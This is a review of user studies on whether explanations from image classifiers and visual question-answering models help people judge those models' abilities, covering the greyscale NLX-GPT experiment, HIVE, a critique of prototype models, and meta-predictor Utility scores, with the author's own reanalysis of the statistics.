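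If explanations reveal what a system can't do, people who read them should give it a low rating for colour and rate its other abilities about the same as they would without the explanations.

### What season is it?

One item is a photograph with the question "What season is it?" With the colour image, NLX-GPT answered "summer" and gave the explanation that the grass is green and the trees cast shadows. With the greyscale image, it answered "fall" and gave the explanation that the trees are green and the grass is dry.

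A participant in Experiment A who got the greyscale version saw a colour photograph of a summer scene and the answer "fall". The system was clearly wrong, and a problem with colour was a plausible cause, since people recognise autumn largely by its colours.

The model in Experiment X had no colour information. A participant also read that the trees are green, which is correct, but the model presumably wrote "green" because trees usually are. To the participant, the model seems to see colour perfectly well, so the fault seems to lie in how it judged the grass rather than in the missing colour information.

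In the paper's example from CLEVR-X, the question is whether there are more large yellow shiny objects than metal things. NLX-GPT correctly answered "no" when given the image in colour, but "yes" when given it in greyscale. Its explanation for the second answer mentioned a big, shiny yellow cylinder, two metal spheres and a metal cube. A participant could see that there was no large yellow shiny object, so the explanation exposes the fault.

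But in CLEVR, only metal objects are shiny, so the answer to this question is "no" for every possible scene. The model's explanation also lists more metal things than yellow ones, which supports "no". A careful participant might reasonably decide that the system can't compare two numbers, but could record that on the questionnaire only through the rating for overall competence.

### Higher ratings for wrong answers

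The table gives the average ratings, with the four combinations of model and dataset weighted equally. A rating of 1 means "strongly disagree" and 5 means "strongly agree".

| The AI... | Greyscale (wrong answers), no explanation | Greyscale, with explanation | Colour (right answers), no explanation | Colour, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recognises colours | 1.74 | 2.20 | 4.45 | 4.43 |
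| recognises shapes | 2.18 | 2.77 | 4.44 | 4.42 |
| recognises materials | 1.88 | 2.52 | 4.32 | 4.38 |
| understands the scene | 1.96 | 2.44 | 4.48 | 4.40 |
| is competent overall | 1.71 | 2.05 | 4.48 | 4.29 |

When the model's answer was wrong, people who read an explanation gave higher ratings on every item, including colour. The paper reports no effect sizes, but the increases range from about a third to two-thirds of a point.

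Sieker and colleagues tested the five increases with the Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether ratings in one group tend to be higher than in the other. All five were highly significant, and colour had the largest p-value ($p = 4 \times 10^{-15}$). The test assumes that all ratings are independent, but each person rated about 16 greyscale items. Under that assumption, the increase for colour is nearly eight standard errors. It would still be about 2.7 standard errors even if ratings by the same person had a correlation of 0.5, so the finding looks solid.

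They conclude that explanations generally make a system seem more competent "regardless of its actual performance". Their averages support this only for wrong answers. For right answers, the four ability ratings barely changed, and the overall competence rating fell. They cite this drop, which was statistically significant by their test ($p = 0.00003$), as further evidence that explanations enhance perceived competence, although it goes in the opposite direction. The drop is less certain than the increases, and would be smaller than two standard errors if ratings by the same person had a correlation of 0.3.

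Most of the drop came from PJ-X, whose competence rating on right answers fell from 4.50 without explanations to 3.71 with them. Participants also found its explanations less fluent than the other models' and a worse fit to the picture. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) describes a similar earlier result, in which implausible explanations led people to underestimate an image classifier's accuracy.

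Explanations here made the ratings depend less on whether the system answered correctly. The gap in competence ratings between right and wrong answers was 2.8 points without explanations and 2.2 points with them.

### Did anyone spot the missing colour?

People in both experiments rated colour below the other three abilities when the system was working in greyscale. Sieker and colleagues hadn't expected this in Experiment A, where participants had only a wrong answer to go on. They found that colour stood out slightly more with explanations, and call this weak evidence that explanations helped. They also describe their results as strikingly consistent across models and datasets, but on this question the datasets point in opposite directions:

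| Greyscale items | Colour | Average of shape, material and scene | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-X, no explanation | 1.77 | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| CLEVR-X, with explanation | 2.10 | 2.75 | 0.65 |
| VQA-X, no explanation | 1.72 | 1.91 | 0.19 |
| VQA-X, with explanation | 2.31 | 2.40 | 0.09 |

Explanations doubled the gap on the coloured blocks, as they should if they help people find the fault, but halved it on photographs. A likely reason is how often the questions mention colour. A colour word appears in 59 of the 64 CLEVR-X questions, which are about blocks, and in 3 of the 64 VQA-X questions, which are about photographs. An explanation about blocks nearly always has to name colours, which a participant can check against the picture. An explanation about a photograph may not mention colour, or may name one that anybody could guess.

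Part of the wider gap on CLEVR-X could come from the rating scale, because ratings without explanations were close to the minimum of 1, which left little room for differences between abilities. The paper doesn't test whether the gap changed, so another study would need to confirm the contrast between datasets.

Sieker and colleagues also calculated BERTScore, an automatic measure that compares the wording of a generated explanation with a reference explanation. It differed by at most 0.02 between the colour and greyscale conditions, while people's ratings were at opposite ends of the scale, so BERTScore alone would not have revealed these effects.

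### How much of it is an illusion

Participants in Experiment X recognised most of the wrong answers, calling 90% of the greyscale answers incorrect, compared with 88% in Experiment A. (The paper gives a p-value of 0.67 for the effect of explanations on these judgements, but the statistic beside it corresponds to about 0.31. Neither value is significant.) Participants also recognised that the explanations were bad. When asked whether the explanation fitted the image, they gave every model a median rating of 1, the lowest possible.

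So people read an explanation they thought was false, for an answer they thought was wrong, and still gave the system more credit than people who saw the wrong answer alone. Fluency may be one reason, as its median rating was 4. But some of the extra credit may have been deserved. The greyscale model had lost only colour, at least directly. If its explanation correctly mentions a cylinder, that is evidence it can recognise shapes, which someone who sees only a wrong "yes" doesn't have. Sieker and colleagues didn't measure how well the models recognised shapes or materials in greyscale, so it isn't clear whether the higher ratings for these abilities were too high or more accurate.

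Colour is the only ability for which the truth is known, because the model had no access to it. The increase in the average rating for colour, from 1.74 to 2.20, was therefore a mistake, but it was fairly small and left the average on the "disagree" side of the scale.

The design made it difficult for participants to do much better. Sieker and colleagues mixed items from all the models, both datasets and both colour conditions so that participants wouldn't get used to one pattern. But they told participants that all the answers came from "an AI system". Because that system seemed to handle colour well half the time, participants couldn't learn that it was colour-blind. The ratings therefore show what people infer from one answer at a time, which isn't quite the mental model they set out to study. A fairer test would give each participant answers from a single model that never receives colour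 information, and it would cost little to run with the same items.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Explanations can improve how people rank a model's abilities while distorting how they rate them. A ranking measures whether people know which abilities are stronger, while a rating also depends on how much credit they give the system overall. This difference may explain why Alipour and colleagues found that explanations help people judge a model's abilities and Sieker and colleagues found that they don't. On CLEVR-X, roughly this happened: every rating rose, and the gap between colour and the other abilities widened.

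The faults also differed. Alipour and colleagues asked about a model's ordinary strengths and weaknesses, which are stable across questions, so people can learn them from examples. Sieker and colleagues created a fault that was absent from the models' training. The models' explanations came from networks trained to imitate explanations of colour images. That training didn't teach the networks to report missing colour, so it is unsurprising that they didn't.

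The results on photographs still conflict somewhat. Explanations improved the rankings in the 2020 study, but in the 2024 study they made colour harder to tell apart from the other abilities. The type of explanation may account for this, since a display of a model's attention to objects and a written sentence give people different things to check. Neither study compared the two types of explanation.

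### Later evidence on ability ratings

No direct replication of the greyscale experiment seems to have appeared by late 2026, but several newer studies bear on what such ratings mean.

People's ratings of a system depend partly on what they expected of it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) varied how a language model's capabilities were described to users, and concluded that their ratings reflected these expectations more than the model's performance. This makes it risky to compare average ratings across studies that introduced their systems differently. Sieker and colleagues used nearly the same introduction in both experiments, but only Experiment X told people that the system could explain itself, a claim that may sound impressive on its own.

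Written explanations also raised ratings in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), where 128 people saw visual explanations of an AI system with and without text by a language model. With the text, they rated their understanding of the system's decisions 0.35 points higher and their trust in it 0.26 points higher. Such gains need a second measure because, as the greyscale experiment shows, ratings can also rise for a system that is failing.

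Participants in that experiment could look at the picture and see that the answer was wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested people who didn't have that advantage. They gave school leavers difficult science and maths problems from an Indian entrance exam, with answers from a language model that were right half the time. They reported that adding an explanation that argued for the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 75% and of wrong ones from 53% to 58%. With 25 people per condition, the five-point increase could easily be chance. But even without explanations, people accepted far more wrong answers than in the greyscale experiment, where they accepted 8% without explanations and 7% with them.

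Blind and low-vision users of a visual model may be unable to check the picture, leaving them with only the model's answer and explanation. In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues propose showing these users a score for how faithfully the explanation describes the image. Such a score could flag the imaginary yellow cylinder, but it would be less likely to reveal a problem in the green trees example, because that part of the explanation was true.

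## HIVE: choosing between predictions with the explanations in view

HIVE (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations) is a framework for testing explanations of image classifiers, which only name what a picture shows. That is a simpler task than answering questions about the picture, but HIVE is still useful here because it measured four things that studies of VQA models mostly measured separately: whether people believe a prediction, whether they can tell right predictions from wrong ones, whether they can name the model's output, and how well they think they understand the model. Kim, Meister and colleagues first described the framework in *HIVE* (2021), and the version they published in 2022 covers 19 studies with 50 people each, or 950 in all.

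### Two kinds of heatmap and two kinds of prototype

Kim and colleagues tested four methods. One was Grad-CAM, the gradient heatmap from the Vicki study. With the other three, the explanation is part of how the classifier works:

- BagNet examines small patches of the picture separately. Each patch contributes evidence for or against each class, and the class with the highest total wins. The heatmap shows this evidence, so someone who could add up the colours exactly would know the output.
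- ProtoPNet learns a set of prototypes for each class, which are small pieces of training photographs. It finds the region of a new photograph that best matches each prototype, scores how similar they are, and picks the class with the highest weighted total. For a bird, it might match the wing in the new picture with a wing from an old one.
- ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. At each step, it checks whether the photograph contains something similar enough to the prototype, and takes one branch for "present" and the other for "absent" until it reaches a class.

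The researchers tested all four on photographs of 200 bird species. They also tested the two heatmap methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 mostly everyday classes. The classifiers were right between 67% and 82% of the time.

### The tasks, and why the names were missing

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that it was right or wrong. This is a form of failure prediction. Each person judged ten photographs, and the model was right on five.

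In the distinction task, participants saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the class they thought was correct. With the heatmap methods, they also did output prediction, choosing the class they thought the model had picked. Output prediction is answer prediction with four options, so random guessing scores 25%. The explanations stayed on screen throughout, whereas some later tests remove them before people predict.

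Kim and colleagues replaced the class names with numbers, such as "Species 45". If the names were shown, someone who knows what a cardinal looks like could reject the prediction "cardinal" without looking at the explanation, and the study would then measure knowledge of birds.

In the 2021 version, adding names reversed which method gave higher accuracy on the distinction task for everyday photographs. Accuracy rose from 27.8% to 45.4% with Grad-CAM but fell from 42.0% to 32.0% with BagNet. Kim and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM's heatmaps are more intuitive for people who know which object to look for, while BagNet's show how strongly the model favours each class, which helps when there are no names.

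The statistics are better than in most of the earlier studies, because Kim and colleagues compared one score per participant instead of pooling all the judgements. But five people saw each set of photographs, so their scores may still have been somewhat similar.

### Accepting right and wrong predictions alike

The supplementary material for *HIVE* gives the agreement results for the heatmap methods. In a second version of each study, participants also saw three example photographs of the predicted class.

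| Method and photographs | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Right accepted, with examples | Wrong accepted, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 83.2% | 63.2% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 83.6% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM, everyday | 70.8% | 55.2% | 78.4% | 56.4% |
| BagNet, everyday | 66.0% | 64.4% | 77.2% | 57.2% |

With Grad-CAM on birds, participants accepted about two-thirds of the wrong predictions and only a slightly larger share of the right ones. The gap of 5.2 percentage points is about 1.1 standard errors, or somewhat more if the people who accepted many right predictions also accepted many wrong ones. With BagNet on everyday photographs, the gap was only 1.6 points.

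Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust whether or not the prediction is right, and call this confirmation bias. But every participant saw an explanation, so the study can't show that explanations caused the trust. People may accept most predictions even without an explanation. The workers who predicted Vicki's failures without any explanation or practice expected it to succeed about 75% of the time, which is more than the 70% of predictions that participants here accepted when shown Grad-CAM on birds.

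Accepting 70% of predictions is not necessarily too much, either. The bird classifier behind the Grad-CAM heatmaps was right on 81% of its test photographs, and participants could not have known that the researchers had chosen equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions. It is more worrying that people accepted right and wrong predictions at such similar rates. A later section treats this inability to tell them apart separately from the general tendency to accept predictions.

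It's hard to see how participants could have done much better on birds with Grad-CAM. They saw a bird, a species number that meant nothing to them, and a heatmap. The researchers had scaled each heatmap separately in this task, so its brightness didn't show how strong the evidence was compared with other predictions. The position of the bright area helped little, because the heatmap's hottest point fell on the bird for 92% of the right predictions and 83% of the wrong ones. The heatmap was also in the right place for the truck that a VQA model called a pickup. Participants' confidence had almost no correlation with how well the heatmap covered the object.

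The example photographs helped, widening the gap to between 20 and 28 points. Most of the change came from people accepting more correct predictions. However, a person with three photographs of a species can compare the birds directly and ignore the heatmap. Testing whether the heatmaps contributed anything would require a group that saw the examples without heatmaps.

### Finding the model's choice but not the right answer

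The distinction and output prediction tasks gave people more to work with, because the researchers scaled the four heatmaps together and so preserved the differences in intensity. The results for Grad-CAM on birds were:

| Question | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which prediction is correct? | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Which did the model choose? | 69.2% | 53.6% |

When the model was right, the two questions had the same answer, so it makes sense that the scores were close. When it was wrong, people still picked out the model's choice about twice as often as they would have by guessing, but they were no better than chance at finding the correct class.

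The 26.4% does not show that participants failed to understand the model. Someone who knew nothing about birds, but could always tell from the heatmaps which class the model favoured and trusted it, would score 100% on the distinction task when the model is right and 0% when it is wrong. To do better on the wrong predictions, that person would need some sign that the model's favourite was mistaken, and four heatmaps of the same bird with no names offer very little. Kim and colleagues similarly say that these methods were designed to show how a model reaches its prediction, not to flag the pictures it is likely to get wrong.

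Output prediction is the fairer test of what a heatmap conveys about the model, and people did reasonably well on it. But they may have done so by picking the most intense heatmap, without knowing why the model predicted that class. This strategy could also explain why their score fell when the model was wrong. The model was probably less certain in those cases, so the heatmaps would have been closer in intensity.

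### Prototypes that don't look alike

Prototype models seem to avoid the problem of a heatmap that highlights the bird without describing it. They present two image patches as similar, and anyone can look at the patches and disagree.

In the distinction task for ProtoPNet, participants saw four photographs, each with explanations for four species. They rated how similar each prototype was to its matching region on a scale from 1 to 4, then chose a species. They chose the correct species 54.5% of the time. Because the researchers used only photographs that ProtoPNet had classified correctly, the correct species was always the model's output. The score therefore measures output prediction as much as distinction, and it isn't comparable with a Grad-CAM average that includes wrong predictions.

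The researchers shortened the task for ProtoTree, which has 511 nodes, because the full explanation overwhelmed people in early trials. They showed participants the model's path down to the last two decisions, then asked them whether each of the two remaining prototypes was "present" or "absent" in the photograph. The two decisions lead to one of four species, and people reached the right one 33.8% of the time. If they were equally accurate on both decisions, they were right about 58% of the time on each ($0.58^2 \approx 0.34$), compared with 50% for guessing. At that rate, someone making nine such decisions in a row would follow the model to the end less than 1% of the time.

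Participants could follow a simple decision tree: before the task, they practised on one that sorts fruit by colour, number and shape, and got 86.5% of the questions right. ProtoTree was harder because they had to judge whether an image "contains something like this patch of feathers", which is much less clear than whether a fruit is "yellow". In the 2021 agreement task, they judged ProtoTree's predictions correctly 53.6% of the time, which wasn't reliably better than guessing. When they instead had to point to the first step they disagreed with, they scored 52.8%. They did slightly better with ProtoPNet, at 60.0%.

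People followed the models' general method, giving higher similarity ratings to the prototypes of the species they chose than to those of the species they rejected (2.9 compared with 2.1 in ProtoPNet's distinction task). But their ratings didn't match the model's similarity scores. For ProtoTree, the correlation between the two was 0.06.

The evidence of such a gap for ProtoPNet is weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. They compared people's average ratings with the model's ranking of its prototypes, using a rank correlation in which −1 means perfect agreement. They found −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other, and neither was significant. But the p-values imply that each correlation used only about ten ranks, too few for even the moderate agreement of −0.52 to be significant.

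### Rating one's own understanding

Participants answered the question "How well do you think you understand the model's reasoning process?" three times, on a scale from 1 ("very poor") to 5 ("very good"). Across all 19 studies, the average rating was 3.7 after they read about the method, 3.8 after the task, and 3.5 after they saw their score.

The drop is small, but with 950 people it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Some participants wrote that they had expected to do better, and nobody wrote that they had expected to do worse. One had thought they had "a good idea of the model" and was surprised to score barely above random guessing.

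The lack of any drop between the first two ratings is perhaps more interesting. People had spent several minutes on a task that many of them were doing badly, but they didn't doubt their understanding until they were told their scores. Their ratings were also a poor guide to how well each group had done. With Grad-CAM on birds, participants in the agreement task gave an average rating of 3.8 before seeing their scores, and they were right about 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Those in the distinction task gave a lower average of 3.5, although they were right about 49% of the time, when guessing would give 25%.

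The drop in ratings averaged about 0.4 points in the agreement studies but only 0.1 in the distinction studies. Participants in the agreement task saw how many of the five right and five wrong predictions they had identified, and a result like three out of five for each looks bad. In the distinction task, where random guessing gets only a quarter right, a modest score may have felt respectable. So the drop probably reflects both how disappointing the scores looked and what people had learned about their understanding.

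The scores don't establish that participants' sense of understanding was an illusion. The rating question was about the model's reasoning process, and someone can know that ProtoTree compares patches and follows branches without being able to say which patches it will treat as similar. The participants who got the fruit tree right and ProtoTree wrong were in roughly that position. Lowering the rating after a bad score might even be a mistake if the score was low because the display didn't contain the answer. The final average rating of 3.5 is still halfway between "fair" and "good". The averages don't show whether the people with the lowest scores lowered their ratings the most, which would be the natural thing to check.

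Participants still valued the explanations after seeing their scores. Kim and colleagues asked how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to use it instead. On average, they wanted 6.2 points more accuracy for low-risk uses, 8.2 for medium-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. One person wanted more accuracy when the stakes were high because there would be "no way for me to question or check its progress". That is a sensible reason for wanting explanations, but the agreement results suggest that these explanations would have helped little with such checks. The wording of the question may also have encouraged high numbers, since it asked what would "convince" people to switch.

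### The 2023 critique

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers*, argue that HIVE doesn't treat prototype models fairly. They have several objections:

- It tested only two such models, on one dataset.
- It asked for ratings on a scale, although people may disagree about what "somewhat similar" means.
- It drew rectangles around the matching regions, which can cover much more of the picture than the model responded to.
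- It relied on species labels, although participants probably couldn't tell 200 kinds of bird apart.
- It sorted the prototypes by species and hid the similarity scores, while the models compare a photograph with all their prototypes and use the scores to decide.

They ran their own tests on six prototype models and three datasets, using outlines that follow the matching region more closely and asking people to choose between pairs instead of giving ratings. People could also answer "both" or "none". Participants accepted 65.5% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 89.6% of ProtoTree's as a recognisable part of the subject. But when they judged whether a prototype resembled its match in a new photograph, the figures were 40.4% for ProtoPNet and 35.0% for ProtoTree. The best model, TesNet, reached only 43.0%.

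This supports HIVE's main finding about prototypes. The objections to the scale and the rectangles are reasonable, but people were still unconvinced by most of the matches after both were fixed. Davoodi and colleagues explain that a model can be accurate even when the closest match is poor, because the photograph only has to be closer to the prototypes of the right class than to those of any other class.

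The objection about species labels is weaker. Participants in HIVE's distinction task only had to judge which patches looked most alike, which required no knowledge of birds. The species names were hidden to keep such knowledge from influencing their answers. Davoodi and colleagues also replaced the names with numbers.

Their best objection is that hiding the similarity scores leaves out part of the reasoning of a model that decides by adding them up. In their third test, they therefore showed people the ten prototypes that responded most strongly to a photograph, each with its class number and a confidence percentage, and asked which class the model had predicted. For ProtoPNet, people were right 96.0% of the time, compared with 54.5% in HIVE.

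But this version has the flaw that Hase and Bansal warned about, because the explanation nearly gives away the output. If seven of the ten prototypes are labelled "Species 12", including the one at 100%, participants can answer "12" without looking at the birds. The instructions told them that the AI chooses according to how similar and how frequent the prototypes are. Davoodi and colleagues also kept only photographs for which the top ten prototypes alone reproduced the model's decision. A control group that saw the numbers but no pictures would show how much the prototypes themselves contributed.

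The result for ProtoPool, another of the models, suggests that they may have contributed little. Its prototypes belong to several classes at once, so each came with three class numbers and people had no simple tally to read. They predicted its output correctly only 48.8% of the time. Davoodi and colleagues take this as a sign that the test can detect a model that is hard to interpret, but it could equally mean that people were counting labels.

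They left ProtoTree out of the third test because its tree structure didn't fit the design. They considered HIVE's tests adequate for ProtoTree, and wrote that HIVE had found the tree structure "interpretable by humans". The evidence for that finding is the practice exercise with fruit, but HIVE's participants did only slightly better than guessing on ProtoTree itself.

### Clearer prototypes

Some developers of prototype models have accepted the criticism. *PIP-Net* (2023), from the lead author of ProtoTree, acknowledges a "semantic gap" between what earlier models treat as similar and what looks similar to people. It suggests that these models were encouraged to be interpretable only at the level of whole classes.

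A single patch is also ambiguous, since a picture of a red wing could stand for the wing's colour, its shape or the texture of its feathers. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) instead illustrates each concept with several patches, and tests this in a study modelled on HIVE's distinction task. People who saw ProtoPNet's single patches didn't do significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing (p = 0.289). Those who saw several patches did, and the difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.003).

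More recent studies use both ratings and tests. *ProDG* (2026) asked people to rate the similarity and coherence of prototypes from 1 to 5, the kind of scale Davoodi and colleagues objected to, but also gave them multiple-choice tasks. In *DisParQ* (2026), 120 people looked at a visualisation of one prototype and then chose which of four regions in a new picture the model would match with it. This task tests similarity through a prediction that has a right answer, and people can't answer it without looking at the pictures, as they could with the tally of species numbers.

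*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a result that conflicts with HIVE's. It compared two groups of 25 people watching an AI agent drive a simulated racing car, one with prototypes of typical situations and one without. The prototypes helped people anticipate the agent's failures but didn't increase their reported confidence. The groups are small, but the study had a control group without explanations, which HIVE's agreement task lacked.

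## The meta-predictor test: predicting after the explanations are removed

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, removed the explanations before the test, whereas HIVE left them on screen while people made their choices. Participants studied pictures together with an image classifier's predictions and explanations, then predicted its output on new pictures without explanations. Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability Recent Advancements in Explaining Large Vision Models* (2024), describes the same study and calls the participant a "meta-predictor", someone who predicts the predictor. Heatmaps helped people predict two of the three classifiers, but not the one that had to tell two kinds of fox apart.

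### Why hide the explanation

Suppose a heatmap were always red when the classifier's output was "wolf" and blue when it was "husky". Anyone who could see the heatmap could name the output every time without learning anything about how the classifier works. Once the heatmap is removed, people have to rely on what they learned about the pictures themselves, such as that the output is "wolf" when there is snow.

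This is harder than reading a display because people have to notice a pattern across several explanations and then recognise it in a new picture without a heatmap. Colin and colleagues let participants look back at the training examples during the test, so a low score is less likely to reflect poor memory. An explanation that helps only with its own picture does not improve the score. For example, a heatmap might show that a classifier ignored the animal in one photograph, which is useful to someone checking that answer, but it may not teach a rule that applies to other photographs.

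Hase and Bansal had already hidden explanations during one of their tests. Colin and colleagues objected that participants in that study saw the correct labels during training, and that the effect of practice between the first and second rounds of predictions could be mistaken for a benefit of the explanations. In their own study, each participant was in only one group and saw the classifier's outputs but not the correct labels.

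### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Every task had two possible answers, because the researchers thought that more would overload people. The three tasks were:

- **Husky or wolf.** The researchers trained this classifier on a biased set of photographs, so that it went by the background (snow or grass) instead of the animal. A good explanation should expose the bias.
- **Two families of leaves.** The families, Betulaceae and Celastraceae, can't be told apart by the shape of the leaf. A non-expert would have to learn from the explanations to look at finer features, such as the veins or the edge.
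- **Kit fox or red fox.** A standard ImageNet classifier often confuses these two, and the explanations were supposed to help people understand why.

In the husky and fox tasks, the classifier was wrong on half of the pictures, so a person who always named the right animal would score 50%. The researchers didn't take this precaution with the leaves because they expected few online workers to know any botany.

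They recruited 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk and paid each $1.40 for five to eight minutes. After screening, they analysed 242 people for the huskies, 240 for the leaves and 241 for the foxes, or about 30 in each of eight groups per task. Six of the groups saw heatmaps, each from a different method:

- Saliency colours each pixel according to how much a tiny change in it would affect the classifier's score.
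- Gradient × Input multiplies that sensitivity by the pixel's own value.
- Integrated Gradients averages the sensitivity while the picture fades in from a blank one.
- SmoothGrad averages the heatmaps of many noisy copies of the picture.
- Occlusion covers parts of the picture and records how far the score falls.
- Grad-CAM makes the coarse heatmaps familiar from the Vicki study and HIVE.

The baseline group saw only the pictures and predictions. A control group saw maps of what stands out visually in each picture, which a program computes without using the classifier. If any colourful map makes people pay more attention, the control group should improve too.

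Each person completed three sessions, each with five training pictures followed by seven test pictures, for a total of 15 examples to learn from and 21 predictions.

### The Utility score

Write $f(x)$ for the classifier's output on a new picture $x$, and $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ for the prediction of a person who has trained on $K$ pictures with explanations. Fel defines the usefulness of an explanation method as a ratio of two accuracies:

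$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

The zero in $\psi^{(0)}$ stands for people who trained on the same pictures without explanations, not for people who had no training. A score above 1 means the explanations helped. The correct label doesn't appear in the formula, so participants get credit for predicting the classifier's mistakes.

For Grad-CAM on huskies and wolves, the three sessions give

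$$\frac{77.6}{55.7} = 1.39, \qquad \frac{85.7}{66.2} = 1.29, \qquad \frac{84.1}{62.9} = 1.34$$

and the average is 1.34. On the foxes, the same method gives 54.4/58.8, 52.5/62.2 and 54.1/58.8, which average 0.90. The formal definition of the overall Utility score is the area under the curve of Utility-$K$, but the published figures match a plain average of the sessions, apart from small differences in rounding.

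| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control (unrelated to the classifier) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| *Average accuracy of the baseline group* | *61.6%* | *75.2%* | *59.9%* |

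Utility scores from different tasks aren't comparable, because the highest possible ratio is lower when the baseline is higher. Someone who predicted every leaf correctly would get a Utility of only 1.33, which is less than Grad-CAM's score on the huskies. It is fairer to compare how much the heatmaps reduced mistakes relative to the baseline group. Grad-CAM reduced them by 54% on the huskies, and SmoothGrad reduced them by 40% on the leaves, so the leaf heatmaps did better than they appear to in the table.

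### Where the heatmaps helped

In the husky and wolf task, participants given Grad-CAM, Occlusion or SmoothGrad explanations did significantly better than the baseline group. As in HIVE, the significance tests used one score per participant. Grad-CAM's gain of 21 points is one of the largest for any explanation method in this literature.

The heatmap worked so well here because it highlighted the snow, and the classifier followed a rule that a person can state in one word. Once people notice this, they no longer need the heatmap. Vicki's answers also followed strong patterns, but workers could learn many of them from the answers alone. People in the baseline group saw the husky classifier's answers and still did little better than chance in the first session, presumably because they were looking at the dogs.

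On the leaf task, Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were significantly better than the baseline. Grad-CAM was not, but its average accuracy was less than one point from that of Integrated Gradients, so the order of the methods on this task means very little. Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method overall because it was the only one that significantly beat the baseline on both tasks.

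The control group provides only thin evidence for their other conclusion, that a wrong explanation is worse than none. It scored three points below the baseline on the huskies, which is about one standard error even if all judgements were independent, and slightly above the baseline on the leaves. The control does show that the gains from real heatmaps on the huskies didn't come merely from seeing something colourful.

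### No help with the foxes

On the foxes, five of the six methods scored below the baseline and the other equalled it. The study could have missed a modest benefit. With 30 people per group and 21 judgements each, it had an 80% chance of detecting a true gain from a single method of about 8 points if the judgements are independent, or about 13 points if judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.1. But if heatmaps were helping, one would not expect all six methods to score at or below the baseline.

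The low scores don't prove harm either. Each score has the same baseline group's accuracy as its denominator, and that group's 59.9% could easily be four points too high by chance. With a baseline of 56%, Grad-CAM's Utility would be 0.96 instead of 0.90.

Colin and colleagues first checked whether the failure on the foxes could be explained by how faithful the heatmaps were. They used a measure called Deletion, which removes the pixels that a heatmap marks as most important and records how quickly the classifier's score falls. The score should fall quickly if the heatmap is faithful. The faithfulness scores showed no pattern that could explain the failure. On the other two tasks, the correlation between faithfulness and Utility was weak and possibly negative, and the least useful methods were among the most faithful.

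This result is awkward for a field that often ranks explanation methods by such metrics. Faithfulness may still matter, because Deletion is only a proxy for it. As Fel notes, such metrics have to replace the removed pixels with something, such as a grey patch, which gives an advantage to methods that use the same replacement in their own calculations. A faithful heatmap could therefore get a mediocre score. A heatmap could also be faithful but too intricate for anyone to learn from.

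To test this, they measured how complex each heatmap was by compressing it as a JPEG, since simpler images compress to smaller files. For the huskies, simplicity correlated strongly with usefulness. The results for the leaves were inconclusive. The heatmaps for the foxes were no more complex than the others, so complexity doesn't explain why they failed.

The best predictor of how useful the heatmaps were was how alike the highlighted regions looked in the two classes. Colin and colleagues measured this with LPIPS, an automatic measure that tracks people's judgements of how different two image patches look. Heatmaps were less useful when the regions were more alike, and for the foxes the regions were very alike with every method. If a heatmap highlights the ears of both foxes, for example, people know to look at the ears but not whether the classifier responds to their length or their colour.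 The researchers describe this as showing people "where" to look but not "what" the classifier detects there.

The explanation is plausible, but a correlation across three tasks can't establish it. Any other difference between the fox task and the other two would correlate with Utility in the same way. Within a single task there are only six methods, so a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant.

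A more basic difference is that the husky classifier's mistakes follow one simple pattern, while the fox classifier's may not follow any pattern that people could learn from 15 pictures. People in the Vicki study practised on 50 pictures and got feedback. If the fox classifier's mistakes depend on many small cues, even a perfect description of them might not help people much in five minutes.

### Showing what the classifier sees

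In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) tried to supply the missing "what" and tested their method on the same three tasks. The method explains a classifier through concepts, which it shows to people as groups of similar image crops.

It starts by collecting pictures that the classifier assigned to a class, including those it got wrong, and cutting them into crops. The network turns each crop into a list of non-negative numbers, which form the rows of a matrix $A$. CRAFT then approximates this matrix as a product of two smaller ones, again with no negative numbers:

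$$A \approx U W^{\mathsf T}$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, a pattern of activity that recurs across crops. The matching column of $U$ records how strongly each crop contains it. CRAFT shows people the crops with the highest values, so someone might see ten patches of snow and immediately recognize the concept. To find out which concepts matter, CRAFT randomly weakens them and measures how much of the variation in the classifier's score is due to each one. It can also draw a heatmap for each concept.

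In the paper's opening example, a classifier labels a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". An ordinary heatmap shows which parts of the picture influenced the label. CRAFT suggests that the classifier identified the ground as dirt and the spacesuit as ski trousers, which people often wear in photographs of snow shovelling.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
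|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without heatmaps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE, an earlier concept method | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |

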